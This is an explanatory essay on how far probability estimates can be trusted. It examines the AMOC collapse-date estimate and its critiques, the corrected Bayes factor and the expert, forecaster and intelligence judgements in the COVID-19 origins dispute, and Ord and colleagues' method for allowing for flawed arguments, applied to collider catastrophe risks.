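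The interval also changed while the data stayed the same. The submitted draft gave 2034 to 2128, the revision gave 2021 to 2079, and the published article gave 2025 to 2095. The current figures come from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's *Author Correction* (2025), which fixed a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years. They had posted the corrected code in a public archive, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), eleven months before the journal published the correction.

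### Changing the assumptions

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the maximum likelihood method on a simulated system that cannot tip. The system's average drifted, and its disturbances became more persistent over time. The method still produced a tipping date every time.

Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the Ditlevsens' method to other records of the real ocean. Ships took few measurements in the 19th century, so the compilers of each dataset filled large gaps. HadISST, the dataset that the Ditlevsens used, fills them in a way that pulls values towards the average where data are scarce. This damps the early variability, so the variance appears to grow as measurements become more plentiful. Of the datasets compared, only HadISST showed variance rising over the whole period.

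In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) challenged the original equation, which contains a tipping point whatever values its parameters take. They added a cubic term, which allows either a tipping point or a smooth, reversible decline. The new equation fitted the fingerprint at least as well, even on two standard scores that penalise extra complexity, and its best fit had no tipping point. They also used it to simulate records in which the AMOC never tips. Three quarters of these passed the original test for rising variance and autocorrelation, and for those the original method typically predicted a collapse around the middle of this century.

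| Change to the calculation | Tipping date | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2065 (2037–2109) | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
| Subtract global warming once instead of twice | 2123 (2075–2288) | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
| Remove a penalty on small values of A | 2042–2834, or 2042–5108 with improved code | Morr and colleagues |
| Replace the penalty with a weaker prior assumption | 2122 (2055–2512) | Morr and colleagues |
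| Use other datasets and fingerprints | Up to beyond 4700 | Ben-Yami and colleagues |
| Carry through the uncertainty in the data | 2050 to never | Ben-Yami and colleagues |
| Use the cubic equation | Never | Morr and colleagues |

The second row comes from the original article. Subtracting global warming once is the established way to build this fingerprint, and it moves the estimated date 58 years later. Morr and colleagues found no compelling reason to subtract it twice, because the Pacific at similar latitudes has warmed at almost exactly the global rate. They also reported that the original fingerprint included ice-covered areas and didn't correct for the size of grid cells. When both problems were fixed, the fingerprint no longer showed a significant warning signal.

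Most readers would never notice the penalty in the third and fourth rows, which is a technical choice. A procedure for producing 95 percent confidence intervals should capture the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that value is. Morr and colleagues simulated records from the Ditlevsens' equation with a known tipping date of 3924, and the procedure almost never captured it. That case is extreme, and the problem seems to fade for dates near the published estimate. But when the true date was 2174, about 15 percent of the intervals were at least as early as the published one, and so ended at least 65 years too soon.

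The Ditlevsens had already answered some of these points during peer review. They argued that a straight line assumes the least when nobody knows the driver, and that the warming effect of carbon dioxide has risen almost linearly. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario, with no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil-fuel economy. The Ditlevsens also argued that requiring variance and autocorrelation to rise together guards against false alarms. This safeguard is weak, because some of the simulated records passed both tests without ever tipping.

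### Evidence that stability is falling

The best defence of the warning is that other evidence supports it. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and found a physical precursor, a minimum in the fresh water that the AMOC transports across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the real AMOC is heading towards tipping. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, ran a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream drifted north as the AMOC weakened, then jumped 219 kilometres within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward drift since 1993, but no such jump so far.

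Some of the critics accept the general warning too. Ben-Yami, Bathiany and Boers, who all signed the 2026 critique, also co-wrote *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025). Ben-Yami and colleagues consider critical slowing down in the AMOC statistically significant even after allowing for errors in the data, provided that researchers rely on autocorrelation or the recovery rate and treat variance with caution. This is consistent with their critique, because the finding is only that the system has become less stable. Calculating a date requires two further assumptions, that a tipping point exists and that the trend will continue until the AMOC reaches it.

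Researchers can test an extrapolation on a simulated collapse, where they know the tipping date. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) ran this test along a line across the South Atlantic at 34°S, using only locations where the warning signal was significant. The true tipping date fell in the middle half of the estimates. The same analysis gave inconsistent dates along the two lines where researchers keep instruments in the real ocean. Dating a collapse may therefore be possible with the right measurements over a long enough period, but nobody has such a record for the Atlantic.

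### What experts and the IPCC have said

Scientists have also estimated the risk through expert elicitation, in which interviewers use a structured procedure to obtain numerical judgements from specialists. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 leading climate scientists for a study published in 2007. All 12 expected the AMOC to weaken as greenhouse gases increased. When asked to assume 4 °C of warming by 2100, eight put the probability of triggering a collapse clearly above zero, and three of those put it above 40 percent. The other four saw little or no risk.

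Elmar Kriegler and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists for ranges of probability instead of single figures, so that an expert who knew little could give a wide range. The questions covered five possible changes: a major change in the AMOC, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift in El Niño. From the answers, Kriegler's team derived cautious lower bounds on the chance of triggering at least one of the five. These were 16 percent for warming of 2 to 4 °C above the level in 2000, and 56 percent for more than 4 °C. Because the bounds cover all five changes together, they give little information about the AMOC alone.

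These judgements are old and differ widely. But they give the probability for a given amount of warming, which makes them easier to reuse than a date that assumes a particular emissions path. The spread also shows that a third of Zickfeld's experts saw almost no danger and a quarter saw a large one, which an average would hide.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales to express uncertainty. Its likelihood scale ties words to probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90, "unlikely" at most 33, "very unlikely" at most 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and grades the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind a finding, along with the degree of agreement. The two scales roughly match the distinction van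 der Bles and colleagues draw between uncertainty about a quantity and uncertainty about the knowledge behind it.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the IPCC's view of a collapse this century as "very unlikely (medium confidence)", which uses both the likelihood scale and the confidence scale. It means a chance of at most 10 percent, based on evidence of middling quality. The summary of the IPCC's 2021 assessment uses only the confidence scale, expressing medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse before 2100, and gives no probability. Its wording doesn't support reading "medium confidence" as roughly even odds of a collapse, or carrying over the older "very unlikely" to infer less than 10 percent, though a reader could easily do either.

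According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues, 2026), the IPCC lowered its confidence in this finding from high to medium in 2021, although none of the latest generation of models showed an abrupt collapse this century. It did so partly because the models left out meltwater from Greenland.

### New simulations in 2026

Mehling and colleagues then added the meltwater to one model, under very high emissions. The effect was small until 2100 but grew later. By 2300 the AMOC had fallen to about 3.5 million cubic metres per second, compared with 7.5 million without the meltwater. A common definition of collapse is an 80 percent weakening, and the AMOC was close to that point. But the decline was gradual, and the current recovered when the researchers lowered carbon dioxide. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued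 Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another simulation, in which the AMOC fell below the collapse threshold and promptly recovered under cooling. Forecasters who predict a "collapse" therefore need to specify whether they mean a very weak current or an irreversible change.

Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, note that scientists currently put the threshold for AMOC collapse at 4 °C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8 °C. In the paper's model, no single temperature marks the threshold, because the outcome depends on how fast carbon dioxide rises. The AMOC stayed stable up to 5.5 °C when the rise was very slow, but collapsed at about 2 °C when it was faster. If the real ocean behaves like this, extrapolating towards a fixed critical value would be the wrong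 calculation, even with good data.

Two of these studies weaken the case that meltwater makes a sudden, irreversible collapse likely, and the third suggests that rapid warming could cause one sooner than a fixed threshold implies. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), an experiment in using AI to write a review in the IPCC's style, assigns low confidence to the timing of any collapse. It also cites simulations in which the AMOC took up to 1,300 years to collapse after crossing its tipping point, so even a correct tipping date might not show when Europe would feel the effects.

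### How a correct interval can mislead

If the Ditlevsens had made no errors in code or data, and their procedure captured the true date 95 percent of the time whenever their equation held, the interval from 2037 to 2109 would be correct given its assumptions. It would still mislead anyone who took it for the range of years in which the AMOC will probably tip. More data would not necessarily help, because a longer record usually narrows an interval and can do so even when the equation is wrong and the system will never tip.

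The equation's fit to past temperatures could not reveal this problem, because the cubic equation fitted them too. Running a rival equation that the data could not rule out did reveal it. A published tipping date should therefore come with the results of such rivals, and its main assumptions should appear in the same sentence as the interval. Morr and colleagues go further and advise against giving the public or policymakers any time frame for a collapse. They have a strong case for the AMOC, since a range from mid-century to never gives hardly any information about timing.

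The critics do not conclude that the danger is small. Boers, a co-author of both critiques, said in Inverse's *Point Of No Return* that such large uncertainties call for more caution than a precise date would. The numbers in the table support this. Within the Ditlevsens' equation, the critics' changes to the penalty make the late end of the interval centuries or millennia later, but move the early end only from 2037 to 2042 or 2055. With the weaker prior assumption, half of the probability still falls before 2122. The cubic equation gives a more reassuring result, but relying on it requires a reason to believe it over the original.

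## Can a probability settle how a past pandemic began?

No one can repeat the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test how it began, but people can compare how well rival accounts explain the surviving evidence. A Bayes factor expresses that comparison as a number. The best-known one in the dispute, published in *Science* in 2022, was about 60 to 1. After corrections it is about 4 to 1, and two critics calculate that it should favor the opposing account. Experts, forecasters and intelligence agencies have also judged the origin, mostly without an explicit calculation that others could correct.

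### How a Bayes factor works

A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying it by the odds someone gave before seeing the evidence gives the odds they should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × Bayes factor

Evidence with a factor of 60 turns even odds, or 1 to 1, into odds of 60 to 1, which is a probability of 60/61, or about 98 percent. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 counts against the hypothesis. The table gives the final probability for three starting points.

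| Bayes factor | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 20% | 69% |

A factor of 60 brings people who started with very different probabilities fairly close together, but with a factor of 4 they can still disagree about which hypothesis is more likely, even if their arithmetic is correct.

### Two lineages of the virus

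The earliest genomes of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, fall into two lineages, A and B, which differ at two of about 30,000 genetic letters. At both positions A matches related viruses from bats, which suggests that A came first. But B turned up in earlier samples and was more common. All 11 sequenced genomes from people directly linked to the Huanan market, a Wuhan seafood market that also sold live wild animals, belong to B.

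Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022), in *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, proposed that both lineages had evolved in animals and then passed to people separately, within weeks of each other. The rival hypothesis is that the virus passed to people once and then split into two lineages. Such a split should leave some intermediate viruses with only one of the two changes. The team found 20 such genomes from before mid-February 2020 but judged that they were probably due to sequencing errors or contamination. The scientists who had produced the genomes confirmed the error in 11 cases.

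To calculate a Bayes factor, the team needed the probability of the virus's observed family tree under each hypothesis. It simulated 1,100 epidemics that each began with one infected person and took hold, let the virus mutate as it spread, and counted the trees that resembled the real one. A tree counted if it had two branches that were two mutations apart, with no intermediates. Each branch had to contain at least 30 percent of the genomes and have at least 100 lineages fanning out from its root. Only 0.5 percent of the simulated epidemics produced such a tree.

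The team estimated the chance that two independent epidemics would both have a large fan at the root by squaring the share of single epidemics that had one, rather than by simulating two introductions. That share was 47.5 percent, which gave a chance of 22.6 percent. The team then weighted the results by the probability of each candidate ancestor of the virus and got factors of 60.0 and 61.6 by two methods.

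The team also varied the speed of the epidemic, the share of cases detected and the minimum fan size, and still found strong support for two introductions. These checks changed the inputs but kept the same flawed comparison, so they could not have revealed the mistakes that others found later.

### Three errors and an erratum

Angus McCowan, writing under a pseudonym on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, reported three errors in the calculation. McCowan (2025), in *Purported quantitative support for multiple introductions of SARS-CoV-2 into humans*, summarises them:

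- A syntax error made the program miss most of the one-introduction trees that qualified. The correct share was 3.1 percent, not 0.5.
- A faulty normalisation, meaning a step that rescales probabilities, inflated the figure for two introductions.
- The program counted some of the probability for two introductions twice when it added up the possibilities.

The team corrected all three errors in an erratum, and the factor fell from 60 to 4.3. The syntax error alone accounts for a factor of about six, and the other two together account for a little more than two. All three had pushed the result towards the conclusion the team proposed. That could be chance, but researchers also tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them.

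### The same evidence on both sides

McCowan also identified a problem that the erratum did not fix. A one-introduction tree had to have two branches of similar size that were two mutations apart, while a two-introduction tree only had to have the fans. Weissman (2025), in *Bayesian Re-Analysis of the Phylogenetic Topology of Early SARS-CoV-2 Case Sequences*, likens this to a burglary in which a witness saw a blue Toyota drive away, and the chance that one suspect drives a blue Toyota is wrongly compared with the chance that the other drives any car.

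The condition on size matters a lot because chance events in the first few weeks determine how fast an outbreak grows. Two outbreaks that start on the same day can easily differ tenfold in size two months later. McCowan simulated 110,000 successful epidemics, combined them in pairs and applied the 30 percent rule to each pair. The share that qualified fell from 22.6 percent to 2.5 percent, which reduced the Bayes factor to 0.5. When McCowan added a model of how the virus might have varied before it reached people, so that every condition could apply to both hypotheses, the factor fell below 0.3.

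Weissman reached a similar answer mostly from the original team's own output:

| Requirement for two introductions | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both outbreaks have a large fan | 0.226 |
| The outbreaks are similar in size | 0.182 |
| The two viruses are two mutations apart | 0.193 |
| **All three** | **0.0079** |

The corresponding figure for one introduction is 0.031, about 3.9 times as large. Expressed as a factor for two introductions, that is roughly 0.25.

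The second row comes from counting pairs of simulated outbreaks. Of 136,503 pairs, 24,818 reached 35,000 cases within four days of each other, close enough to meet the size rule. The third row is less certain because nobody knows how much the virus varied in whatever animals carried it, so Weissman averaged over a range of possibilities. The assumption most favourable to two introductions would raise 0.193 to 0.27, and the evidence would still favour one introduction by about 2.8 to 1. If we ignore the number of mutations and correct only for size, the published factor of 4.3 becomes 0.78, which is close to neutral.

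These two reanalyses are not independent, since McCowan noticed the imbalance first and gave Weissman the script that extracted the data. Both also assume the original model of the epidemic. Weissman points out that the model sampled 7,500 genomes from each simulated epidemic, whereas the real dataset had 787, so real intermediates would have been easier to miss. Allowing for that would further favour a single introduction.

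Pekar and colleagues accepted the three corrections and still favour two introductions, at 4.3 to 1, in their corrected article. They also gave reasons that do not depend on the disputed comparison. Viruses gather mutations at a fairly steady rate, and lineage B had more than expected if it descended from A in humans. On that evidence alone, they calculated a factor of 48 against A as the ancestor, or 11 without the genomes linked to the market. Earlier coronaviruses, including the one that caused SARS in 2002, had also jumped to people repeatedly. A defender of two introductions can add that the critics' allowance for mutations depends on assumptions about animals that nobody has sampled.

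Other researchers doubt the starting data. Weissman cites Jesse Bloom, who argues that the early genomes are too few and too unevenly sampled to identify the ancestor reliably. Weissman also cites Lv and others, who found intermediate viruses in a fuller dataset and concluded that a single introduction was more likely. Pekar and colleagues had warned that their models covered a period before anyone was sampling the virus, so nobody could check the models against observations.

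The correction went as far as it did because the code and simulation results were public. Jonathan Pekar, the article's first author, also helped Weissman find the right files.

### From introductions to an origin

None of these factors gives the probability that the pandemic began with animals. One infected animal could have started it by infecting one person. Two introductions fit more naturally with a market where many infected animals were on sale, but an accident in a laboratory or during fieldwork could also infect two people. Weissman's reanalysis does not address this question, but the journal version of the argument, *An Article in Science on Covid Origins Contains a Fundamental Error*, concludes that the correction makes the results less compatible with an origin at the market.

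How much less depends on two further probabilities, which the family tree cannot supply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two introductions had a 50 percent chance if the virus came through the animal trade and a 10 percent chance if it came from a research accident. Suppose also that the tree bears on the origin only through the number of introductions. Someone who starts with even odds on the origin would then end up as follows:

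| Bayes factor for two introductions over one | Probability of an origin in the animal trade |
|---|---|
| 60 | 82% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 40% |

The reversal lowers the answer about the number of introductions from 98 percent to 20 percent, but it changes the answer about the origin much less. If two introductions were equally likely under both origins, the tree would be no evidence about the origin. A news report that "genetic analysis gives 98 percent for the market" would therefore have been wrong even if the code had no errors.

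The calculation also leaves out most of what people argue about, such as where the first patients lived, what the city's laboratories were doing and why China withheld records. Someone could assign a Bayes factor to each of these and multiply the factors, but most of the inputs would be personal judgements, and the multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. Two organisations asked people for their overall judgement instead.

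### Asking experts and forecasters

*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of scientists conducted for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) gives the view of superforecasters who work for that company. In both, "research-related accident" includes infection with a natural virus during research, so the term does not imply that anyone engineered the virus.

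| | Expert survey | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 168 people, mostly virologists and epidemiologists | 54 forecasters, some with medical or scientific training |
| How they took part | Anonymously and separately | In an online discussion of over 750 comments |
| Natural origin | Mean 77%, median 90% | 74% |
| Research-related accident | Mean 21% | 25% |
| Dissent | One in five gave at least 50% to an origin other than natural | Ten thought an accident the most likely cause |

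Ackerman and colleagues invited 1,138 experts, dividing the places among six regions by each region's scientific output. Only 15 percent completed the survey. People with firm views may have been more willing to answer, or people who feared controversy may have been less willing, and we cannot tell which from the survey. If the other 970 experts would have given a natural origin an average probability of 60 percent, the mean for everyone invited would be between 62 and 63 percent.

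The survey also excluded people in countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China and Russia, to protect respondents from pressure and retaliation. This makes the answers more candid, but it leaves out the scientists who were closest to the first cases.

Survey respondents reported which studies of the origin they knew, from a list that included a fictitious paper to catch people who claimed to have read more than they had. The question was a sensible precaution, since a virologist may know a great deal about coronaviruses and very little about the Huanan market. Respondents who reported knowing at least four of the studies gave much the same answer as those who knew fewer. Perhaps the studies merely confirmed what people already thought, or perhaps most answers rested on general knowledge of how past outbreaks began and only a little on the Wuhan evidence. In either case,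 the 168 answers cannot be counted as separate examinations of the evidence.

The averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the probability of a natural origin at 96 percent or higher, while others thought it unlikely. Half of all respondents said major gaps remained in research on the origin, and only 12 percent said no more research was needed.

Good Judgment, by contrast, chose its panel for accuracy. Its superforecasters rank in the top 1 to 2 percent of more than 100,000 people. They spent ten weeks on the problem and read arguments for both origins from a list that noted the erratum to the Pekar article. They agreed fairly well about how often viruses jump from animals, but disagreed most about the behaviour of Chinese officials. Some took it as evidence of a cover-up, while others thought an authoritarian government would react that way to any crisis.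 Forecasting elections may train people to interpret such behaviour, but nobody can score their answers about the virus because its origin is still unresolved.

The group's estimate also changed, though nothing in the world had. The group first put the probability of a natural origin at 73 percent. The estimate fell to 67 percent after the client, John Halstead, sent questions and readings, then rose to 74 percent after more discussion. Halstead also co-wrote the expert survey.

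The two panels' averages are close but far from independent. Both panels drew on much the same published research, and the forecasters knew that most scientists favoured a natural origin. Multiplying the panels' odds as if they were separate evidence would give about 90 percent, which neither average supports.

A judgement is also hard to correct after the fact. When the Bayes factor fell from 60 to 4.3, anyone could see which steps had changed, but there is no way to tell how much of an expert's 90 percent estimate came from remembering the original 60.

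### What "low confidence" means

US intelligence agencies usually attach a level of confidence (low, moderate or high) to their judgements to describe the quality of the information and reasoning behind them. "Low confidence" generally means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about their sources. It does not mean that the agency thinks its conclusion is probably wrong. If an agency says with low confidence that a laboratory origin is "most likely", readers cannot tell whether it puts the chance at, say, 55 percent or 80 percent. The IPCC's confidence scale is similar and is easily misread in the same way.

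The agencies' views have shifted over time:

| | Natural origin more likely | Laboratory origin more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | One agency | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI and Department of Energy | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI, Department of Energy and CIA | One agency |

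The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, from August 2021, reports that the agencies agreed the virus had probably first infected people in a small-scale exposure no later than November 2019. The Community's June 2023 report attributes most of the disagreement about the origin to the different weight that agencies give to intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. The FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, for different reasons. All the agencies considered both a natural and a laboratory origin plausible, all rejected the idea of a biological weapon, and almost all thought that nobody had genetically engineered the virus.

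In January 2025, the CIA moved from being undecided about the origin of COVID to judging a lab origin more likely, with low confidence. Klepper (2025), in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reports for the Associated Press that the change did not result from new intelligence. The agency had begun the review under President Biden, and John Ratcliffe, the new director appointed by President Trump, ordered its release. Without new evidence there is no new Bayes factor, so the CIA must have reweighed the evidence it had or become more willing to commit itself. Although the change made headlines around the world, the shift in probability may have been small.

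### What the documents released in 2026 show

In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, released two memos after a lawsuit. Its covering letter lists seven other agencies and departments that had withheld parts of them (ODNI, 2026). *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, by the campaign group that brought the lawsuit, describes the readable parts. The later memo, from January 2025, attributes the CIA's shift to a decision to define its position more precisely. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but their names and the reporting are blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell whose confidence changed, by how much or in which direction.

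Two days after the covering letter, ODNI published 67 more items, most of them internal emails. The files show that analysts disagreed from the start. In March 2020 an analyst at the National Intelligence Council emailed colleagues, advising them to set a very high threshold before concluding that the virus came from experiments to enhance viruses. In the same email, the analyst described a trained coronavirus virologist as undecided and perhaps leaning towards that explanation. When officials looked for outside reviewers in July 2021, they mentioned Anthony Fauci most often, until one official objected that many people would see a conflict of interest.

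A CIA officer named Erdman made a more serious allegation to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2026. According to Reason, Erdman testified that the CIA had suppressed its own analysts' conclusion that the virus came from a laboratory, and had retaliated against those who stood by it. Senator Rand Paul said at the hearing that officials had leaned towards a laboratory on 12 August 2021, but that the conclusion had changed by the time the assessment came out five days later. Erdman's group found no document explaining the change, according to the campaigners' report *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*. The CIA called the hearing dishonest political theatre, according to *CIA Officer Testifies Fauci Swayed COVID Origin Analysis* on the news site Particle.news. The missing explanation is consistent with both political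 pressure and an ordinary disagreement that nobody wrote down.

Official summaries have been less careful than the assessments behind them. According to one of ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology is "now widely viewed" as the source of a leak that started the pandemic. But in the office's latest released tally, more agencies favour a natural origin than a laboratory one. Scientists' published conclusions can also differ from the odds they give in private. A later section discusses an example, the 2020 paper "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2".

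### The case for each origin

The case for an animal origin rests partly on the precedent of SARS. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* recounts that SARS reached people through civet cats in the live-animal markets of southern China, and that the civets had probably caught it from bats. In Wuhan, the earliest known clusters of patients had links to the Huanan market. Débarre (2023), in *What we can and cannot learn from SARS-CoV-2 and animals*, reports that genetic traces confirm that animals that can catch the virus were present there. These animals were on the side of the market with the most human cases, in a corner where comparatively many samples contained the virus. But investigators took those samples after the virus had spread widely among people there, so the samples cannot show that any animal was infected. Critics add that the early case records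 may overstate the market's role if doctors looked for patients there first.

The case for a research accident begins with the outbreak's location, a city with an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market's supply chain. A US national laboratory argued in May 2020 that the institute had the capabilities and research activities that an accidental release would require. The virus's spike protein also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch that helps the virus enter human cells. The analyst who urged caution in March 2020 accepted that the site looked consistent with laboratory modification, but noted that coronaviruses in bats also exchange genetic material and could have acquired it naturally. Having the capability does not mean an accident happened, and no published record shows that the institute had the virus, or its immediate ancestor,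 before the outbreak.

Each side can point to evidence that the other should have been able to find but has not. Missing evidence counts for less when people could not search thoroughly, so China's refusal to share records weakens both arguments. Because of that refusal, the World Health Organization's advisory group did not rule out a laboratory leak in 2025, although it leaned towards an animal origin. The group gave no probability. Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale (2021) had also favoured a natural origin in *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy*, but argued that science could offer only probabilities.

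The superforecasters named discoveries that would change their minds, including an ancestor of the virus in an identifiable animal host and a record of Chinese researchers ordering DNA sequences that unequivocally matched SARS-CoV-2. Evidence that clear would have a Bayes factor so large that it would hardly matter whether someone had started at 20 percent or 80 percent.

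## Can a very small probability be believed?

Correcting three coding errors cut the odds in the COVID-19 dispute from 60:1 to about 4:1. An error can matter far more when a catastrophe's calculated probability is one in a billion, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation is probably much larger. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out what a reader should believe after seeing such a figure. They applied their method to the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. The method also helps with a dispute over laboratory-made influenza, in which two estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

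### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader needs P(X), the probability with the possibility of error included:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a paper reports a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would hardly change if the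 reported figure were one in a trillion.

The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The other two numbers are the same throughout the table.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

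A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who finds a fatal flaw in a safety report has roughly the same evidence as before reading it, so their earlier estimate of the probability of X is a reasonable starting point for P(X|not A).

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in an argument: a wrong theory, a wrong model built on a good theory, and a mistake in the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error, because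 one piece of software used imperial units and another was designed for metric ones.

The argument is sound only if it passes on all three counts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

The division is useful because each kind of error needs a different check. Rerunning the code may expose an arithmetic error, but it will not reveal a missing reaction.

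To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields:

| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal faced the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Wrong drug doses in hospitals | 1–2% |
| Flawed statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
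| Spreadsheets with errors | About 88% |

None of these rates measures how often safety arguments in physics fail. Most spreadsheet errors do not change the conclusion, and many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff have less time to check their arithmetic than physicists do. The rates give little support for any exact value of P(not A), but they make it hard to defend a value as low as one in a million.

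Physicists evidently underestimate how often their measurements are far off, although a bad measurement is not the same thing as a bad safety argument. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) analysed 41,000 measurements from several sciences. If the stated uncertainties were right and followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard errors about once in 1.8 million pairs. In particle physics, 2.4 percent of pairs did, about 40,000 times as many. Physicists at one collider did not know for years that electric current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing their magnets.

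### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN, near Geneva, critics warned of three dangers. A collision might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might make a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

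The main reply is that cosmic rays have already caused collisions as energetic as the LHC's, and the Earth has survived them. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's own safety report, estimates that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match the LHC's collisions have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

Turning this observation into a small probability proved difficult. A 1999 analysis by Dar and others put the risk from strangelets at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the stated bound.

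Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found mistakes in how physicists had interpreted their results. Dar's team wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound on the risk was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. Another team described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

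Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They argued instead that if disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours, on planets that formed before the Earth. From this they derived an upper bound of one in a trillion per year on the risk of a collider disaster.

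Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that Tegmark and Bostrom's argument contained "a fundamental error". If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after the planets form, a planet's chance of surviving a given time does not depend on when it formed. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region of space before any planet formed there. Kent also objected that the bound assumed natural events were at least 1,000 times as likely as a collider to cause a disaster, when under the most cautious assumptions the factor was only 10. That change alone raises the bound to one in 10 billion.

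Within a few years, critics found serious problems in several of the few published bounds, a rate much higher than one in a thousand. But the sample is tiny, and none of the problems was evidence of an actual danger.

### Several arguments for the same conclusion

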